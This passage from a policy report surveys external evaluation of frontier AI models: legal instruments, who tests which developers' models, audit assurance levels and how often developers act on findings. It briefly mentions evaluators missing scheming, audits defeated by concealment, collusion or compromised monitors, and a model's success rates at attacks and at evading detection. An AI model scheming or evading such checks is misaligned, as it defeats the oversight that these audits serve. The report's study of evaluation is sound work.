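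### Passing an audit without an evaluation

The instruments already adopted differ in what they ask outsiders to do.

| Instrument | Legal force | Role of outsiders | If a developer doesn't comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Binding since January 2026 | None required; the developer publishes its approach | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | Binding from January 2027, audits from January 2028 | Audit compliance with the law every year | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
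| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, but helps show compliance with the AI Act | Evaluate the model, with two exceptions | Harder to show compliance; the Commission can enforce the Act |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Assess whether the company's controls work | No legal penalty |
| Executive Order 14409 | Binds agencies; voluntary for developers | Government agencies test hacking ability | Developers may decline to take part |

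Suppose the developer in the imagined release earns $2 billion a year and launches another model in 2028. Its published framework promises external testing "as appropriate", the phrase Charnock and colleagues found in both Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's policies. The developer decides that external testing isn't appropriate for this model. It hires an auditor, who confirms that the developer published the framework, ran the internal tests it had promised and reported its incidents.

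The developer could pass the Illinois audit. It could also satisfy the accord's third layer if the auditor checked the developer's monitoring. But if the developer had signed the EU Code and neither exception applied, it would have broken the Code, because no outsider tested the model.

Conversely, the developer could give the biosecurity group 20 working days, a helpful-only version and everything else specified in the Code, and receive an excellent evaluation, but still violate the Illinois law if it hired no auditor that year. The evaluation would help the public judge the claim about beginners and viruses, but not the claim that staff monitor everything the model does inside the company.

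The Illinois audit also gives developers a reason to promise less. An auditor can easily see when a company has skipped a specific external test that its framework requires before every release, while a promise to test "as appropriate" is much harder to break.

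## Which practices are routine and whether findings are acted on

Because the law requires so little outside testing, most of it happens only when a developer agrees to it. This makes it hard to tell an established practice from a favour that a company has granted a few times. It is reasonable to call a practice routine if it passes four tests:

1. Developers do it for most of their major releases.
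2. At least three developers do it.
3. The terms are public, including what evaluators could see and what they could publish.
4. It would continue if a developer's managers turned against it, because a law, a binding contract or an outside body requires it.

Annual audits of listed companies' accounts pass all four. A company can't skip next year's audit because it disliked this year's.

### Seven practices

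The table applies the tests to seven practices in external evaluation, as of early December 2026.

| Practice | Most major releases | Three or more developers | Public terms | Survives without goodwill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Yes, at the leading developers | Yes | Partly | Mostly no |
| Published threat models | No | No | No | No |
| Stated scope | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |
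| Disclosed elicitation | No | No | Partly | No |
| Deep access | No | Partly | Partly | Mostly no |
| Unrestricted publication | No | No | Partly | Only for released models |
| Follow-up on findings | No | Partly | No | No |

None of the seven practices meets every criterion, though testing before release comes closest. Threat modelling does badly because when SaferAI checked twelve developers, only Meta and xAI had published concrete scenarios. Ziosi and colleagues also say that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

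Scope is reported better, partly because of California's disclosure rule, though a developer can comply without explaining what the tests left out. OpenAI's advice on what reports should disclose is voluntary. None of the three reports that Reed and colleagues graded fully described elicitation, even though all three were unusually detailed.

Evaluators of unreleased models can rarely publish their findings without restrictions. Charnock and colleagues cite METR's pilot as a precedent for publishing without the developer's approval, but the companies in that pilot could still make redactions.

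### Who tests which models

METR's public list of its model evaluations covers three years. Of the 12 reports METR wrote in partnership with developers, seven are about OpenAI's models, three are about Anthropic's and two cover both companies. The other three reports on the list are about Chinese models. None is about a model from Google, Meta or xAI.

Only two of the 15 reports date from 2026, one on GPT-5.6 Sol and one on Claude Opus 5.5. METR spent much of that year on risk reports and whole companies, so the low count doesn't mean it was less active. The list also has no report on Claude Fable 5.1, although Anthropic's system card for that model cites METR's tests of automated AI research. Not every partnership involves testing before release. METR published its report on GPT-4o in August 2024, three months after OpenAI launched the model.

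The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compared the flagship models of nine developers. It used evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered.

| Developer and model | Outside testers named | Deepest access reported | Publication of results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | AISI | Unreleased checkpoints, with full chain of thought for alignment tests | Evaluators may publish after company review |
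| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | AISI, CAISI, Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular | Helpful-only model, with chain of thought where needed | Pre-release results need approval |
| Google, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis | Filters switched off in the tester's field | Google publishes its own summary |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Apollo Research, Irregular, SecureBio, Scale AI and four others | Helpful-only model | Not specified |
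| xAI, Grok 4.1 | None | Not specified | Not specified |
| Z.ai, GLM-5 | None; the company commissioned no tests | None | None |
| DeepSeek V4, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max, Mistral Large 3 | None | No public mention | No public mention |

External testing before release has therefore spread to at least four developers, but not to the whole industry. The clearest evidence from China is Z.ai's explicit answer that it had commissioned no such tests. The silence of DeepSeek, Alibaba and the French developer Mistral is weaker evidence, since a company can arrange tests without announcing them.

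xAI is an example of that problem. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), xAI reported that it had commissioned outside tests and given testers a helpful-only model, but it did not name them. Readers can't ask an unnamed evaluator what it found or check its independence. Google has become more open. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues noted that Google DeepMind often mentioned outside assessors without naming them, and by June it had named three.

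The same few evaluators appear repeatedly. Apollo Research tested models for three of the four developers. This makes good use of scarce expertise, but if Apollo's methods miss some kind of scheming, they may miss it in all three companies' models.

The timing of external testing also varies. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that its external testers finished only after many of its teams were already using the model, whereas Meta's finished before many teams were using its model. Meta's order is better for catching risks from internal use. OpenAI and Google each gave their longest-running tester between two and three weeks, less than the EU code's 20 working days.

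Newer releases suggest that Anthropic and OpenAI have continued the practice. Anthropic's system cards for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 both have a section called "External testing". Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* names AISI and Apollo Research as testers of that model, which OpenAI documented in September 2026.

Irregular also tested GPT-6 Astra and published its own account, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. The model's average success rate was 100% on simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% on finding and exploiting software flaws, up from 85%. Its success rate on avoiding detection rose only from 51% to 52%. Irregular concluded that attackers could use the model to pose a meaningful risk to real systems, though not to fully hardened ones. Irregular will need harder tests to measure further progress in the two areas where the model scored 100%.

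### How much of the testing outsiders do

Developers still produce most of the published evidence. According to *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, 68% of the 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards were internal. The third-party work was limited, came repeatedly from the same organisations and in some cases depended on funding from the developers being evaluated. A short quiz and a three-week attack on safeguards each count as one evaluation, so the percentage is a poor measure of outsiders' influence.

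Uplift studies are rare, whoever runs them. The Future of Life Institute found none in the reports on the nine flagship models. Anthropic had run two for Claude Opus 4.6 but none for Opus 4.7, and OpenAI had mentioned no randomised trial since its GPT-5 system card ten months earlier. Skipping an expensive study is reasonable for a minor update, particularly if an earlier result still applies, but it is harder to defend the more a model differs from the last one tested this way.

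### Testing without the developer's permission

Anyone can test a model after its release, so this work should depend less on developers' goodwill, but it became harder in June 2026. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Claude Fable 5 through public access because the model refused some of their prompts or passed them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. On one benchmark, ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100%, so a score there would be poor evidence of what Fable 5 could do.

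Anthropic had good reason to restrict a model with strong hacking abilities. The restrictions also provide useful evidence about the product customers receive. But evaluators now need Anthropic's help to find out what the underlying model can do. As developers put stronger protections on more capable models, independent tests of their abilities will probably depend more on the developers' permission.

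The EU's code of practice is the main attempt to make testing before release less voluntary. However, Brundage and colleagues list Meta and the Chinese developers among the notable companies that had not signed it by January 2026. Meta's extensive use of outside testers therefore can't be attributed to the code.

### The distance from an audit

Brundage and colleagues used nine dimensions to compare outside assessment of AI systems in January 2026 with the full audits they would like to see.

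| Dimension | Practice in January 2026 | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Sparse and inconsistent | Rigorous standard reports, with reasons for redactions |
| Access | Mostly the same as the public's | Similar to a trusted engineer's |
| Rigour | A fraction of the effort of the best internal teams | At least equal to other safety-critical industries |
| Standardisation | Separately negotiated contracts | Clear professional norms |
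| Continuous monitoring | One-off tests | Constant monitoring, with findings downgraded as systems change |
| Scope | Mainly models' capabilities | The whole company, including security and governance |
| Scale | A few volunteers | Every frontier developer |
| Independence | Reliance on the developer's goodwill | Secure access and funding, whatever the findings |
| Maturity of the field | A few specialist groups and government bodies | Many auditors, both specialist and general |

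The comparison rests partly on the authors' experience, because little research has been published on some of these points. Many of them also work for evaluators, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could benefit if auditing grows. But their description of current practice fits the independent counts of who tests what.

Access and scope have since changed the most, through METR's pilot and the first embedded evaluations, but only in a few cases. Independence has changed little because developers still decide which evaluators to invite.

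The proposed audits have a wide scope to prevent what Brundage and colleagues call abstraction errors, in which auditors are right about the part they examined but wrong about the company. For example, the biosecurity group might correctly conclude that the imagined model gives beginners little help, but the developer may also have an internal version with fewer restrictions that the group never saw. The developer may loosen a filter a week after the test, or connect the model to new tools that make a harmless system dangerous. Or the public product may be secure while the model's weights are stored on a poorly protected server, where a thief could steal them and then run the model without any filters.

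Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers which of these errors an audit could have caught. Their cost estimates are rough, and their dates for the top two levels depend on large investments being made soon.

| Level | Length and access | What auditors could still miss | Estimated cost | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; API access to several versions and some private information | Undisclosed systems and deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 | Already |
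| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial view of the model's internals, safety documents and staff interviews | Problems outside the samples and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models and authority to examine anything | Compromised monitoring tools or collusion | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; hardware checks and surprise inspections | Completely new ways of evading checks | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

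At AAL-1, auditors take most of the company's statements on trust. An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on evidence it gathers itself, for example by repeating some of the company's tests and checking that the audited model is the one customers use. Audits at both levels can expose sloppiness but are unlikely to catch a company that deliberately deceives its auditors. An AAL-4 audit should catch such deception, and Brundage and colleagues think it might one day help countries verify an agreement on AI. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

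METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic resembles an AAL-2 audit in its length and its use of interviews and private data. But METR examined how much AI was speeding up research and did not set out to verify the company's safety claims as a whole, so the assessment arguably falls short of a full AAL-2 audit.

Finding enough qualified people and persuading companies to show them sensitive material will probably be harder than paying for audits. A $1 million audit would cost less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any developer that Illinois will require to hire an auditor.

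### What developers have promised to do

An evaluator's warning is more likely to change a decision if the developer has already committed to act on such a result. Stelling and colleagues looked for such commitments when they scored twelve developers' safety policies in December 2025. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. The low scores are unsurprising because the criteria come from industries with decades of experience. But a policy that combined the strongest commitment any developer had already made on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

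The gap was widest in governance, where the combined policy would score 75% and the median developer scored 20%. Seven of the twelve developers scored zero on involving internal auditors. Only Anthropic described in detail an executive role similar to a chief risk officer. Every developer scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many policies used phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development, and did not make clear who would make the final decision.

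The scores measure written commitments, so a developer with a vague policy may behave better than its score suggests. Scoring also involves judgement, although Stelling and colleagues published the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores. A vague policy still matters to outside evaluators, because if the biosecurity group finds that the model helps beginners, it can't hold the developer to a limit the developer never set.

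The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger levels. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. An alarming finding from an outside evaluator is therefore less likely to trigger a pause automatically, though a developer may reasonably doubt that stopping alone would make the world safer.

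### How often companies respond in public

The most direct evidence on whether developers act on findings comes from the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Stephen Casper and three colleagues published in November 2026. They collected 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026 and identified 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.

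The team classed 211 of these findings as adverse, meaning that each came from empirical work on an identifiable model or developer and pointed to a possible safety hazard under developers' own published policies. Of the 211, 179 also met the team's predefined criteria for significant risk. The team then looked for a public response from the company to each of the 179.

It found no adequate response for 154 of them (86.0%). An adequate response had to be a specific and proportionate mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and the company had to document it publicly with explicit attribution.

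These conditions exclude many responses, some only because of how the developer announces them. Suppose the imagined developer adds a biology filter because of the biosecurity group's report. If it announces that it has "strengthened safeguards", the response is neither specific nor attributed to the group. If it announces a new filter for virology protocols, the response is specific but still not attributed. The same filter would probably count only if the developer linked it to the group's tests and the researchers judged it proportionate to the risk.

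Policymakers responded even less forcefully than companies. The Belfer Center team documented some uptake in policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings (19%), and only one involved binding action. The team contrasts this with oversight in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. Brundage and colleagues note, for example, that European product safety authorities can order a recall.

### Why a missing response does not prove inaction

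A developer may fix a problem privately, perhaps because describing the fix would help attackers. Its own staff may have found the problem first, in which case it has no reason to credit an outsider. It may already have replaced the model, or it may have planned the safeguard before the evaluation began. Companies had only about three months to respond to findings from August 2026 before the study appeared.

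The true rate of action could therefore be much higher than 14%. If developers had dealt with half of the 154 findings without disclosing it, they would have acted on 102 of the 179, or 57%, but nobody outside the companies knows whether half is a realistic estimate.

Other features of the study could make developers look more responsive than they are. A documented filter can count as a response even if nobody outside the developer has checked that it works. The sample also contains only published findings, so it leaves out any that a developer or evaluator kept confidential.

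Publicising a fix makes a company look responsible but also means admitting the fault, so a company's silence is only weak evidence that it did nothing. It strongly indicates, however, that the public usually can't tell whether companies act on findings, which is a serious failing in a system meant to let people check developers' claims.

Casper also co-authored the auditing paper by Brundage and colleagues and the review by Ziosi and colleagues, so these three critical accounts are not fully independent.

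### Evidence that some findings lead to changes

OpenAI gives a more favourable account, saying that work with the American and British government institutes, on testing capabilities and on safeguards against biological misuse, "led to concrete improvements in our systems". OpenAI is an interested party and doesn't list the improvements. The claim is still plausible, because the institutes had deeper access than most evaluators and could report weaknesses while OpenAI still had time to fix them.

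It is also compatible with the Belfer Center's result. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that some evaluators prefer to keep their full findings private, and gave testing by the two institutes as an example. Many of the fixes that a search of public documents would miss may therefore come from the evaluators who work most closely with developers. Academics who publish a flaw in a released model have no such relationship, and the developer may never tell them what it did in response.

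The clearest public record of follow-up is still OpenAI's response to the reviewers of gpt-oss. Most of the resulting changes improved the experiments and the paper rather than a model's safeguards, so they helped measure the danger but did not necessarily reduce it.

Some companies also offer bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting weaknesses. The Future of Life Institute describes bounties of up to $35,000 at Anthropic and $25,000 at OpenAI for attacks on biological safeguards. A payment shows that the company accepted the finding, but not that it fixed the problem. Both companies require confidentiality from participants, so the public may not learn whether a finding was accepted or the problem fixed. Google lets researchers choose when to disclose a flaw, provided they give notice. It promises to fix bugs "in a sensible timeframe" but sets no deadline.

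### What proper follow-up would involve

In computer security's well-tested model, companies hire penetration testers to break into their systems, rank the weaknesses by severity and recommend fixes. The companies make changes and the testers try again, often over several rounds. Brundage and colleagues point out that testers can take an attacker's approach and still work with companies to solve problems.

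Kalkar and colleagues propose something similar for the independent verification organisations that American states are starting to license. A company would document what it had done about each problem and why, and send this to both the verifier and the public body that oversees it. The verifier would then retest the system in the setting where people use it and check that the correction had not caused related problems.

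In the imagined release, the biosecurity group would first repeat the requests that had worked. It would then reword them, because a filter might block the original requests but miss similar ones. Finally, it would check that the filter still let students and doctors ask ordinary questions about viruses. The group would need access for longer than a normal pre-release test allows. Under a voluntary arrangement, the developer would decide what happens if the second test also fails.

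Developers could make their responses easier to trace without waiting for such a system. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a change log that records revisions made to its discussion of alignment six days after publication. A similar log for safeguards could give the date of each change, the finding that prompted it and the evaluator's name. If the details would help an attacker, the developer could name only the general area and let the evaluator confirm that the fix worked.
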